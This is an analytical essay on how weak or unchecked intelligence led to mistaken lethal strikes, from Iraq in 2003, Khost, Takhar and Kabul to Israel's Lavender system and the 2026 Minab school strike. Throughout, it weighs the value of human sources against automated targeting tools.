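A person on the spot could, in principle, make up for the phone's weakness by pointing out the right house. Human Rights Watch cites press reports that a human source did verify the phone's position in al-Mansur, a wealthy district of Baghdad, on 7 April. But accounts differ on what anyone had seen. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a tip that Saddam had entered a restaurant with other leaders. Fox News describes intelligence that his sons were meeting in a house, and reports that informants afterwards said they had seen Saddam go in but not come out.

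The bombs exploded 47 minutes after the tip. A B-1 bomber was flying over western Iraq and needed only 12 minutes to reach the target. During the other 35 minutes, the information went to the air operations centre, to the mapping agency that worked out coordinates, and back to the Gulf, while officials discussed whether to attack. A Defense Department official told Human Rights Watch that this left too little time to estimate the danger to civilians adequately. The 47 minutes also gave Saddam enough time to leave, and by December officials believed he had left minutes before the attack.

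The four bombs destroyed three homes. Residents said they had seen no sign of Saddam or anyone from the government, and American troops who excavated the site in June found no evidence that he had been there. Officials later admitted that even at the time they had not considered the intelligence solid. The following year the CIA said only that he had "possibly" been at the site.

Urgent strikes on leaders were fast partly because a looser rule applied to them. Commanders normally needed Rumsfeld's approval for a strike likely to kill 30 or more civilians, but officials told Jehl and Schmitt that these strikes were exempt. The targets whose intelligence went out of date fastest therefore also got less review.

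### The Pentagon's reply

When Human Rights Watch published its findings, a Central Command spokesman responded that the military had used "precise methodology and extreme caution" in choosing targets. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Notes Toll of Cluster Bombs, Strikes in Iraq*, the Pentagon also said it supported positions obtained from phones with other sources. Two days earlier, General Richard Myers, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had called the vetting of targets "exquisite", although he was answering questions about children killed in Afghanistan.

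The claim about other sources is probably true, and Human Rights Watch accepted that the military had looked for corroboration. The Dora Farms strike relied on several informants and a satellite image, and the al-Mansur strike reportedly relied on an intercept and a witness. But the claim doesn't answer the criticism, because the Pentagon did not explain how often such sources had been right, or why the strikes had never killed the intended target even when the sources agreed.

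Jehl and Schmitt quote a more candid insider, Marc Garlasco, who called the campaign an "abject failure". He had run the Joint Staff's cell for targeting Iraqi leaders during the war, then joined Human Rights Watch and helped write its report. He had an interest in defending his new employer's findings, but he was also criticising his own work. Brigadier General Robert Cone, who directed the military's centre for learning lessons from operations, had conceded in October 2003 that the intelligence needed for such attacks had fallen short of expectations.

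## Afghanistan, 2009 to 2021: a double agent and two mistaken identities

By 2009 American forces had fixed some of the problems with their strikes on Iraqi leaders. A drone could follow a car for hours and fire soon after an order, which gave the target less time to leave. Watching for hours did not help, though, if analysts had misidentified the target.

At Khost in 2009, the human source was secretly working for al-Qaeda and killed the CIA officers who had come to meet him. In Takhar province in 2010, US forces followed a phone to the wrong man without asking any of the many Afghans who could have identified him. In Kabul in 2021, a drone followed an aid worker's car, and the Americans apparently had no source nearby who could identify him. Analysts made the predictions in these cases using informants, phone intercepts, tracking tools and drone video, not today's AI.

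### A doctor who offered a way into al-Qaeda

Humam al-Balawi, a 32-year-old Jordanian, treated patients in a Palestinian refugee camp and wrote calls for martyrdom on extremist websites under another name. Jordan's General Intelligence Department (GID) arrested him in January 2009. According to a Washington Post account carried by NBC Connecticut a year later, GID officers questioned him for three days, threatened to jail him and end his medical career, and hinted at trouble for his family. They said they would leave him alone if he went to Pakistan and infiltrated radical groups there.

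Accounts differ on whose idea the trip was. Joby Warrick, a Washington Post reporter who wrote a book about the case, says in WESA's *The al-Qaida Triple Agent Who Infiltrated the CIA* (2011) that al-Balawi offered to go. In NEFA Foundation's *An Interview With The Shaheed Abu Dujaanah al-Khorasani* (2010), a transcript of a video that al-Qaeda released after his death, al-Balawi says that his Jordanian handler, Captain Sharif Ali bin Zeid, proposed it. He says he could hardly believe his luck, because he had already been trying to join the fighting. The Jordanians and the CIA thought they had little to lose, since they would be no worse off if al-Qaeda killed him.

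Al-Balawi left in March and went silent for about four months. In the autumn he sent bin Zeid a video of himself with Atiyah Abd al-Rahman, a close aide to Osama bin Laden. The CIA, which took over the case in the second half of the year, asked him for drone targets. In November he reported that he was treating Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaeda's second in command, and described the man's health. No Westerner had seen al-Zawahiri since 2002, according to *The Triple Agent*, Garber's review of Warrick's book in the CIA's own journal. The CIA's director, Leon Panetta, briefed President Obama.

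On 30 December a trusted Afghan driver brought al-Balawi to the CIA's base at Khost, near the Pakistani border. Guards let the car in without searching him, and 14 people were waiting to greet him. He got out on the far side of the car, began to chant and set off a bomb under his clothes. It killed seven CIA officers and contractors, bin Zeid and the driver.

The CIA had wanted to question al-Balawi in person and then give him equipment that would help it set up strikes on al-Qaeda's leaders. He gave much the same account of the meeting's purpose in his video. If he had gone along with the plan, he would have become the human check on the CIA's drone targets.

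### What the CIA had checked

Washingtonian's *CIA Releases Report on Deadly Afghanistan Bombing* (2010) reprints a message in which Panetta told staff that al-Balawi had already provided information that was "independently verified" and had "confirmed access within extremist circles". Both statements may well be true. The table shows what he is known to have supplied and why al-Qaeda could let him supply it.

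| What al-Balawi supplied | What the CIA could compare it with | What it cost al-Qaeda |
|---|---|---|
| Video of himself with senior figures | What it knew of the men's appearance | Almost nothing |
| Descriptions of what drone strikes had done | Its own knowledge of the strikes | Little, because the strikes were over |
| Al-Zawahiri's medical history | Information collected over many years | Little, because the CIA already had it |
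| Leads for operations in Pakistan, according to officials | The results of those operations | Possibly the lives of some members |

These comparisons tested whether al-Balawi had access to al-Qaeda, but the CIA also needed to know whose side he was on. A real spy could have accurately described al-Zawahiri's illnesses, but so could an agent whom al-Zawahiri was helping. A correct description therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1 on the question of loyalty, as in the earlier calculation for a controlled source. The British exploited the same weakness in 1944 by letting their double agents send Germany true details.

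The video should probably have counted against al-Balawi. Former Jordanian intelligence officials told the Post that al-Qaeda was especially suspicious of Jordanians because the GID had so often tried to infiltrate it. Its security men watched how newcomers ate, slept and prayed, and even a man who passed did not get near the inner circle. Al-Balawi seemed to have reached it within months. If one real spy in a hundred could get that close, while al-Qaeda could arrange it for any agent of its own, the video would have raised the odds that he was al-Qaeda's agent a hundredfold.

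The drone reports were a weak test for a different reason. The CIA had asked al-Balawi to name targets, which would have meant giving up living al-Qaeda members. He instead described the aftermath of strikes, and according to Warrick his handlers were pleased that he followed directions and reported from the ground. They seem to have counted this as a success, although he had not done the harder task of naming targets.

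It is unclear whether al-Balawi ever gave up anything valuable. He said that he sent invented coordinates and false locations, and included accurate details only when his side thought the enemy already had them. But he was speaking in a propaganda film and could hardly admit to helping the CIA kill his comrades. Officials told the Post that the CIA had used his information in operations in Pakistan, and that in retrospect these successes looked like sacrifices by al-Qaeda. The officials also had an interest in saying so, because valuable reports would make the decision to trust him look more reasonable. If they are right, even asking him to locate a living target might not have exposed him, since a former Jordanian officer thought al-Qaeda "would give up a lot to get at the CIA".

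Whether al-Balawi ever met al-Zawahiri is also disputed. Brookings' *The remarkable case of the triple agent and the bombing in Khost* (2019) describes al-Zawahiri as running the deception himself. Some Jordanian and American officials doubted that the two had met, but Panetta said in October 2010 that the CIA still believed they had been in contact. Either way, al-Qaeda could have given al-Balawi the medical details.

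### The warnings before Khost

Darren LaBonte, a CIA officer in Amman who worked closely with bin Zeid, said al-Balawi was "too good to be true". He worried that too many people were involved, that the case was moving too fast and that al-Balawi was dictating the terms. LaBonte went to Khost anyway and died there. Case officers in both services had also questioned how quickly al-Balawi had got so close to al-Qaeda's leaders.

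The most specific warning came 25 days before the attack, when another Jordanian intelligence officer told his CIA counterpart in Jordan that al-Balawi might be a double agent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA inquiry finds ‘systemic breakdowns’ in Afghan bombing that killed agents*. The CIA officer did not tell headquarters or the team in Afghanistan. Panetta later said that the suspicions were not clear enough and that withholding them was a reasonable decision, though a wrong one.

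That defence is weaker because this was not the only doubt. One Jordanian's vague suspicion might mean little by itself, but it would have meant more to someone who also knew of LaBonte's worries and al-Balawi's history. Al-Balawi had once tried to join the insurgency in Iraq, and his wife had translated admiring books about bin Laden and Saddam Hussein. A Jordanian official who read his essays after the attack said he would have tested such a man 20 times before believing him once. But the same history made al-Balawi useful, because al-Qaeda was never going to welcome a moderate.

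Fox News' *CIA finds widespread security shortcomings led to Afghan attack* reports that some people inside the CIA were suspicious about three weeks before the bombing, but that these suspicions "were balanced against the confirmed intelligence the informant had provided". This was the central mistake, because al-Qaeda could have supplied that intelligence if al-Balawi was working for it. The confirmed intelligence was good evidence only against the suspicion that he was inventing his access.

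The CIA did send a team to Khost to find out whether he was telling the truth, but the officers expected at worst a liar. Warrick notes that the agency had dealt with plenty of frauds but never with an agent who wanted to blow up his handlers. The CIA had put off the real test of his loyalty until the meeting, then ran the meeting as though he had already passed.

### What the CIA's review found

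Panetta set up a task force of experienced CIA staff, and had two outsiders, the former ambassador Thomas Pickering and the former CIA official Charles Allen, review its work. The task force concluded that al-Balawi "was not fully vetted" and that security at the base was insufficient. It blamed failures of communication, documentation and management across several parts of the agency, and an intense determination to complete the mission. It held no individual responsible.

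Garber adds that al-Balawi never underwent formal counterintelligence vetting, a separate investigation of whether he worked for the enemy. Warrick's book offers three reasons: the CIA was busy with two wars, an allied service had recruited him, and policymakers badly wanted a success against al-Qaeda. The CIA therefore relied on the Jordanians' trust in him instead of checking him itself. That trust should have carried less weight, since the Jordanians had seen much the same evidence and had a similar interest in believing it.

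So many parts of the CIA were involved that nobody seemed to know who was in charge. Some officers discussed the case by email and instant message instead of official cables, so important information did not reach everyone who needed it. The news about al-Zawahiri reached the White House, but doubts raised in chat messages could easily be lost.

Charles Faddis, a retired CIA officer, called the failures "gross negligence". He said he had held hundreds of meetings in hostile places with potential agents, and that failing to search one of them was unthinkable. A Panetta aide said the CIA had not wanted the base's Afghan guards to search al-Balawi, but Faddis said someone could have searched him in the car.

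Panetta accepted 23 recommendations, including searches of everyone entering a CIA base and a new group in the Counterterrorism Center to vet high-risk sources. A search would have saved the people at Khost, but only the vetting group would have had a chance of catching a double agent who arrived without a bomb, accepted the CIA's equipment and used it to direct missiles at the wrong house.

### Takhar, 2010: one phone and two names

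On 2 September 2010, American aircraft attacked a convoy in Takhar province in northern Afghanistan. ISAF, the NATO-led force, announced that it had hit the Taliban's deputy shadow governor, the second-ranking official in the movement's unofficial provincial government. It said he also belonged to the Islamic Movement of Uzbekistan. In its statement, reprinted in the Dutch blog post *Reconstructie aanval in Takhar met burgerdoden van 2 September 2010* (2011), ISAF said intelligence had followed insurgents travelling in a sedan along remote roads. It estimated that 8 to 12 insurgents were dead or injured, although no ground force had been able to check the site immediately.

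The man they killed was Zabet Amanullah, a former Taliban commander who had laid down his arms in 2001. He was working for his nephew, Abdul Wahab Khorasani, who was running for parliament, and the convoy was part of Khorasani's campaign. Khorasani survived and spoke to journalists from his hospital bed.

In *The Takhar attack*, a report for the Afghanistan Analysts Network, a research group, Clark (2011) traced how this had happened. She interviewed survivors, witnesses, police, senior Afghan officials and senior officers of the Special Forces unit that carried out the attack. Her report is unusually good evidence because most accounts of such strikes give only one side.

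The intelligence began with calls made by Muhammad Amin, the Taliban's deputy shadow governor of Takhar. At some point the analysts began to treat "Zabet Amanullah" as Amin's alias. They then followed phones they believed were Amin's to a different man, who really was called Zabet Amanullah.

An error of this kind can sustain itself. Suppose that a commander often calls an old comrade, and analysts wrongly conclude that the commander has taken over the comrade's phone. When the comrade gives his own name in a call, they think the commander is using an alias. They add the comrade's journeys to the commander's pattern of life, so further tracking produces a more detailed record of the wrong man. The analysts can use this record to correctly predict where the phone will be tomorrow, and each success makes them more confident that the commander is carrying it.

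The targeters in Takhar were wrong about who was in the car, although their tracking was precise enough to find it on a country road. In Iraq in 2003, a phone's position had been too imprecise to identify a particular house.

### Who could have corrected the name

Almost anyone in Takhar politics could have told the Americans who Zabet Amanullah was. emptywheel's *Killing Democracy with Bad Intelligence* (2011), which quotes Clark's report at length, describes him as a prominent local figure and a former human rights worker who had survived three periods of imprisonment and torture. The analysts never looked into his biography. The Independent's *Intelligence failures 'led to deaths of Afghan civilians'* reports that Afghans, including senior officials, could not believe that anyone had taken him for anything but a civilian.

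Honest human sources were therefore within reach, but nobody asked them. The provincial governor, Abdul Jabar Taqwa, complained that the Americans had attacked a campaign convoy without coordinating or telling the provincial authorities. The Americans could have asked several people who Zabet Amanullah was, or looked for him among the workers in a public election campaign. Neither step required telling local officials about a strike, which the Americans may have feared would warn the target. Either one would have led them to a well-known man with a family, a past and a job, which an insurgent's alias should not have done.

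Asking an informant whether Amin was travelling in Takhar would have been much less useful. Amin really was the deputy shadow governor, so an honest informant might have said yes, and the analysts could have taken that as confirmation that they were following the right phone. They needed to ask whether the two names belonged to the same man, but apparently they did not think this was in doubt.

### The evidence that Amin was alive

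Michael Semple, a researcher at Harvard, interviewed Muhammad Amin in Pakistan after the strike. To check that he was not an impostor, Clark compared what Amin said about himself with the biographical details the Special Forces had given her and the accounts of two other independent sources. The accounts matched. Amin came from a recognised family in Takhar and was still an active Taliban commander.

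The military nevertheless stood by its identification. Officers told Clark they had irrefutable technical evidence that the two men were one person. When she pressed them about the existence and death of a real Zabet Amanullah, they said they had been targeting the telephones, not tracking a name. Frontline's *Kill / Capture* (2011) reports that the US still maintained it had killed a "significant" Taliban leader.

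The answer about telephones does not resolve the objection, because tracking a phone does not by itself show who is using it. The unit never published its technical evidence, but that evidence would have to be extraordinarily strong to outweigh an interview with the man supposedly killed.

The mistake about one man also changed how the military classified the people with him. Clark counted nine other dead, all civilians working on the campaign, while Frontline gives a total of eight dead. ISAF said the dead were insurgents and noted that it had seen several passengers with weapons. But a candidate's companions might well carry guns in a province with an active insurgency. The weapons looked like confirmation mainly because the analysts already believed a Taliban commander was in the car.

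### Kabul, 2021: a white Toyota

On 26 August 2021, as American troops were leaving Afghanistan, a suicide bomber killed 13 of them and 169 Afghans at a gate of Kabul airport. Intelligence reports indicated that another attack was imminent and would involve a white Toyota Corolla. On 29 August, a US strike cell in Qatar found a white Corolla that seemed to fit the reports, followed it for eight hours, and then fired a Hellfire missile at it.

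The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for Nutrition and Education International, which the ACLU describes as a humanitarian organisation based in the United States. The missile killed him and nine members of his family at their home. CIVIC, an organisation that works to protect civilians in war, lists the dead: Ahmadi; his sons Zamir (20), Faisal (16) and Farzad (10); his cousin Naser (30); and five younger children, Arwin (7), Benyamin (6), Malika (3), Somaya (3) and Hayat (2).

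A white Corolla was a very weak clue because it was among the most common cars in Kabul. If there were 1,000 of them and one belonged to a bomber, the description alone would give any particular Corolla a one in 1,000 chance of being the bomber's. The cell must have had other reasons for picking out Ahmadi's car, but the full report on the strike is classified. The Intercept (2021) calls the evidence used for such strikes "often razor thin" and notes that the inspector general's public summary left out the specific intelligence.

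### How errands became evidence

Ahmadi spent the day driving colleagues around the city and loading containers of water into his car. The people watching thought the containers might be explosives. Someone preparing an attack might make stops, pick up passengers and carry heavy things, just as an aid worker does.

Confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for what one already believes, can make such behaviour look like strong evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after the first sighting there is a 10 percent chance that a car belongs to a bomber, and that analysts then make one observation an hour for eight hours. If each observation is equally likely for an aid worker and a bomber, the chance stays at 10 percent. But if the analysts treat each as one and a half times as likely for a bomber, their estimate rises to 74 percent. Each misjudgment is small,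 but they compound, so a longer watch makes the error worse.

The observations also depend on one another. Once the watchers think the driver is a bomber, a house he visits looks suspicious and a man who gets into his car looks like an accomplice. When the two men go on to a second address, it looks like a meeting between plotters, although the suspicion of both men comes from the original guess about the car.

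The remedy is to ask what an aid worker would do that a bomber would not. Ahmadi ended his day by driving home to a compound full of children. A man finishing work had more reason to go there than a man on his way to attack the airport, so the drive should have lowered the estimated probability that he was a bomber. It also gave the cell a reason to wait and see who came out to meet him.

### The inspector general's findings

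Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, led a 45-day investigation. He interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved in the operation, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*. His team also reviewed the intelligence and communications that the strike cell had at the time. He attributed the mistake to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021).

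Said found no violation of the law of war and no individual conduct amounting to criminal negligence. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) quotes him as describing "an aggregate process breakdown". According to The Post Millennial's *Pentagon watchdog investigation finds no evidence of misconduct in Afghan airstrike*, he concluded that US forces believed that the car was the one in the warning and that they had to hit it before it got closer to the airport. He recommended doing more to prevent confirmation bias.

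The finding that they sincerely believed this bears on criminal blame, but it doesn't show that the method was sound, because confirmation bias affects sincere people too. A useful safeguard would be to have someone who had not spent the day following the car argue that it was harmless before the cell had permission to fire.

The investigators also found evidence of a child in the video two minutes before the launch, according to Coffee or Die's *'Evidence of a Child' Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*. The evidence was fleeting, and Said did not consider it negligent to have missed it. The investigators knew to look for children, whereas the cell had been watching for signs of a bomb for eight hours and could easily have missed other things.

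In the days after the attack, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called it "a righteous strike". On 17 September the Pentagon admitted that it had wrongly targeted Ahmadi, and Milley called the attack a "horrible tragedy". Military documents released to the New York Times in 2023 show that analysts had concluded within hours that the strike had killed children.

### Nobody nearby to ask

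The strike cell worked from "over the horizon", meaning outside the country. Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes* attributes the problem to how the intelligence was interpreted rather than to the intelligence itself. The cameras followed the car, but they could not show who Ahmadi was or what was in the containers. A neighbour or a colleague could have explained both.

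By then the Afghan government had collapsed, the Taliban controlled Kabul, and American forces held little more than the airport. Any remaining informants would have been hard to reach and slow to answer. The loss of sources on the ground probably contributed to the mistake, although the public findings do not establish how much. Even with a good network, the cell would have had only a few hours to find someone who knew the driver, and would have had to do so without alerting him in case he was a bomber.

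A human source may also have supplied the original warning. According to Coffee or Die, General Kenneth McKenzie, who headed US Central Command, admitted that on-the-ground intelligence about an imminent attack was flawed. That could mean an informant was wrong, or only that the Americans misunderstood events in the city. If an informant did report a white Corolla, the report may have been accurate but about a different car. The cell still had no one who could tell it that this car belonged to an aid worker.

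## Gaza and Minab: target lists too long to confirm one by one

In Kabul, a strike cell followed one car for eight hours without finding anybody who knew its driver. The Israeli military's list of suspected fighters in Gaza reached 37,000 names in 2023, and the U.S. military hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran in a single day in 2026. No intelligence service is known to have enough human sources to check every name or building on lists that long. Most of these targets got only the checks an officer could make at a desk.

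### From a few dozen names to 37,000

The main public account of how the Israeli military used Lavender is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*, an April 2024 investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that the software drew on surveillance of most of Gaza's population. It scored almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller group. People above a threshold became potential targets, even if they were low-ranking. In the first weeks of the war, there were as many as 37,000 potential targets.

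Before the war, the army reserved this treatment for senior commanders. According to Abraham, an officer had to cross-check the evidence that a man was a senior commander, then find out where he lived and when he was at home, which was feasible for a few dozen people. In a 2021 book published under a pen name, the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, complained of a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets and proposed using machines to relieve it.

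Once the army had approved Lavender's lists for general use, officers no longer had to examine the raw intelligence or the software's reasons. One officer said people often acted only as a "rubber stamp". This officer normally spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male. At that rate, one officer could get through all 37,000 names on the list in about 26 eight-hour shifts.

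### What a 10 percent error rate means

The approval followed a check of several hundred names, which found that about 90 percent belonged to the armed groups. If the same rate holds for a list of 37,000, about 3,700 people on it did not belong. With a sample of 300, for example, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 2,400 to 5,000.

The estimate also applies only to the threshold in force when the army drew the sample. Officers told Abraham that the threshold kept changing, and that under a broader definition of membership the software began to pick out police officers and civil defence workers. It is also unclear what the checkers compared the names with. If they used the same intercepts and files as the software, they would have missed the errors in those records.

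Checking that the person was male would have removed very few mistakes. Suppose that all the real members on the list were men, and so were 95 percent of the people listed by mistake. The check would remove 185 of the 3,700 mistakes and raise the chance that a remaining name was right from 90 to 90.5 percent.

A neighbour could easily have spotted some of the errors the officers described. Lavender sometimes marked a man because he had the same name and nickname as a fighter, or was using a phone that had once belonged to one. The Americans had made much the same mistakes in Takhar.

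A human check would also have removed real members from the list, though. If the army had been able to ask a source about every name, and had dropped everyone the source called innocent, it would have removed 3,145 of the 3,700 mistakes but also almost 5,000 real members. This assumes that each answer was as reliable as the driver's in the earlier arithmetic, right 85 percent of the time for members and non-members alike. The remaining list would have been 98 percent right and about 8,100 names shorter. A commander under pressure to produce targets might have seen this mainly as a loss, even though it would have spared more than 3,000 people who should never have been on the list.

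### Finding them at home

The army used a second system, called "Where's Daddy?", to time strikes. According to The Conversation, it monitored people whom Lavender had marked and alerted the military when they returned home, often to their families. An alert could be out of date by the time the bomb fell. Officers told Abraham that a long time sometimes passed between the alert and the bombing, and that the army had bombed houses and killed families when the marked man was not there.

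The two kinds of error compound. If a name has a 90 percent chance of being right and the man has a hypothetical 80 percent chance of still being in the house, both are true in only 72 percent of strikes, assuming the errors are unrelated. Neither percentage covers who else is in the house, which matters greatly when the strike is on a family home.

Someone in the building could have answered all of this in a short call. But the service would have needed a willing person there, a safe way to reach them under bombardment, and enough time to do the same for each house.

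To save time, the army also stopped checking whom it had killed in strikes on low-ranking suspects, according to Abraham's sources. It thereby lost the best way to find out whether the 10 percent figure still held. The American campaign against Iraqi leaders in 2003 had the same weakness, even though it involved only 50 strikes.

### Why the few inside sources go to commanders

Suppose a service has 50 inside sources in a territory, can safely contact each of them once a week, and settles one name with each contact. Checking 37,000 names would take 740 weeks, or more than 14 years. Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that for every name, at least one of the 50 sources knows the person. A source in a commander's household may know nothing about a young man on the other side of the city.

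So the service has to choose whom to ask its sources about, and it will usually choose the commander. Every question puts the source in danger and may reveal whom the service is interested in. That risk is easier to justify for a man it has hunted for years than for one of several thousand riflemen. Abraham's sources said the army made a similar choice with weapons, preferring cheap unguided bombs for junior suspects because it did not want to waste expensive ones on them.

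Intelligence services use human sources to check the targets who are easiest to identify without them. A senior commander's face and family are usually known, and his file is thick. A service may know a low-ranking suspect only as a phone number and a score, so it is more likely to have the wrong man, and it almost never has an independent source who could reveal the mistake.

Recruiting thousands of casual informants might not help, because they could act on private grudges, as critics said informants did in Phoenix. A neighbour might also be afraid to defend a man suspected of belonging to Hamas.

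Little is known about how human reports entered the Israeli systems. Lavender's known inputs are mostly technical. The military describes the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, which could include informants' reports, though the description does not mention them. Such reports could also have affected the examples from which the software learned. One officer who had worked with the data scientists was troubled that civil defence workers had been labelled as Hamas operatives in the training data. If informants supplied any of these labels, Lavender would have learned their mistakes too.

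### The Israeli military's answer

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone was one. It described its information systems as tools for analysts, and said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it met the legal definitions.

An officer can formally comply with such a directive in 20 seconds, so the denial does not rule out what the officers described. The number of names that analysts rejected would be much better evidence. If a tenth of the list was wrong and the examinations were thorough, analysts should have rejected about one name in ten. Neither the military nor the officers have said how many were rejected.

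The officers' account also has less independent confirmation than the amount of coverage suggests. According to Fortune (2024), +972 shared the accounts with the Guardian, so two publications were reporting one set of interviews. The newest evidence, from 2026, gives the military some support, since Israeli personnel in the experiments with a replica targeting system were warier of the software than of human colleagues. But those participants did not have thousands of names waiting for review. The officers' story is probably right about the early weeks of the war, because it is detailed and damaging to the people who told it, but it is weaker evidence about how the army worked later.

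### A school in a military database

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a US strike hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, across from a naval base that was apparently the intended target.

The most detailed findings come from a Bloomberg investigation of September 2026, which relied on officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article hostile to the Trump administration, summarises the investigation at length. In this account, two Tomahawk cruise missiles killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. In March, Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 civilian deaths. Iranian state media put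 the toll at 168 children and 14 adults, according to KEYT. The first two totals are minimums, so all three may be compatible.

President Trump at first suggested that Iran was to blame. By 11 March, a US military investigation had preliminarily concluded that the United States was responsible, as the New York Times reported and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) discussed the next day. The strike had relied on outdated targeting data. According to Chennamkulath's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026), the basic problem was that the site had changed but American databases still listed it as a facility of the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's ideological army.

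The changes had been visible from above for years. Walls and separate entrances appear to have cut the school off from the base by 2017. A 2018 satellite image showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found Google Earth images that showed a play area as early as 2017 and, from 2022, walls separating what is now a clinic from the buildings around it. An American analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database.

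### What anyone in Minab knew

A parent, a bus driver or a shopkeeper could have told the Americans that the building was a school and that children would be in class on a Saturday morning, since Saturday is a school day in Iran. The service did not need an inside or secret source to learn this.

There was also no hurry, because a report that a building is a school stays useful for years. A report collected in 2018 would still have been right on the day of the strike. The usual excuse that human sources are too slow therefore does not apply to fixed sites.

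Two obstacles would have remained. One is that nobody had a reason to ask informants about the site, because the database labeled it as military and planners consult informants when in doubt. The Americans in Takhar had also failed to ask.

The other obstacle is getting corrections to the targeting staff. An analyst employed by the United States had written a correction nearly seven years before the strike, but it was in a disconnected system. A shopkeeper's report could have ended up there too. More sources would have helped only if their information reached the record that the targeting staff used.

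The Decoder describes a check that some targeting experts favour, in which software would compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. This would be far more practical than asking informants about every building, and fairly independent of the military's database. It could also identify the few sites worth asking someone on the ground about. However, it would not find a school that is missing from public maps, and it would not help check a list of people.

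### The dispute over AI's role

In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that the early speculation about AI was wrong and that people had made the error. Bloomberg's later account describes a larger role for software. Staff used Palantir's Maven system to prepare and vet lists of proposed targets in minutes instead of hours. Some personnel at Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag the record for Minab.

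Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. The additions suggest that the check was technically possible, but they don't prove that the earlier version was defective, since a company can improve a product that worked as specified.

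The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relays a third version, from CNN. Three sources told CNN that staff ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", although the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts. This seems to conflict with Bloomberg's report that Maven flagged nothing. Both could be true if the alerts concerned only the age of a record, while staff expected Maven to detect errors in its contents. An alert about age is also easy to dismiss. If most records on Iranian sites were old, the same warning would have appeared on most targets, giving staff no particular reason to recheck this one.

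The accounts differ less than their headlines do. A person failed to update a database, and other people chose not to re-check it. The software let a few staff process so many targets that a re-check became hard to fit in, and it may also have made them believe that a machine was already re-checking the data.

More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds, though many people were working at once and some of the targets had been on file for years. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. Meanwhile, the Pentagon had cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90 percent, Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed Minab. At ten minutes per target, the one person left on that team would have needed about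 21 eight-hour days to review the first 1,000.

### An inquiry without a published report

A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. Another official, quoted by KEYT, attributed the later delay to the need to examine failures going back years. On 13 July, members of Congress demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

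In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff the report would not be released until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The Pentagon had still not released it by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Until it does, the details about the 2019 note and what staff expected of Maven depend on anonymous officials, some of whom may prefer to blame a database, a budget cut or a contractor.

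### Somalia before and after Maven

Minab was a single strike, but in November 2026 Airwars, which records civilian harm from air strikes, tried to find out whether AI had changed the results of a whole campaign. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) compares all the strikes in Somalia that Airwars attributes to US forces in the two years before December 2017 with those in the two years after. The US military introduced Maven's image-recognition software that month at Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures. The last row of the table is a simple division.

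| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the old rate of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. By that estimate, 35 of the 54 additional deaths were due to more strikes and 19 to more deaths per strike. The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is less certain than it looks, because it compares about 9 strikes with a little over 30. If the underlying share had not changed, a difference of that size would still occur by chance roughly one time in four.

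The rules also changed in March 2017, when President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". This removed the requirement of near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, and lower-ranking commanders could then approve strikes. Maven arrived nine months later, so the "before" period includes some strikes under the looser rules, and there is no clean way to separate the effects of the rule change from those of Maven.

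Shabibi does not claim that Maven caused the deaths. The narrower conclusion, that there is no evidence for advocates' claim that AI reduced harm, is sound. It does not show that AI made each strike more dangerous, since the Pentagon has not disclosed which strikes used the software and may not know. Asked about the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed in Iraq in 2024, a military spokesperson told Airwars (2026) in March 2026 that there was "no way of knowing" whether particular strikes had involved AI.

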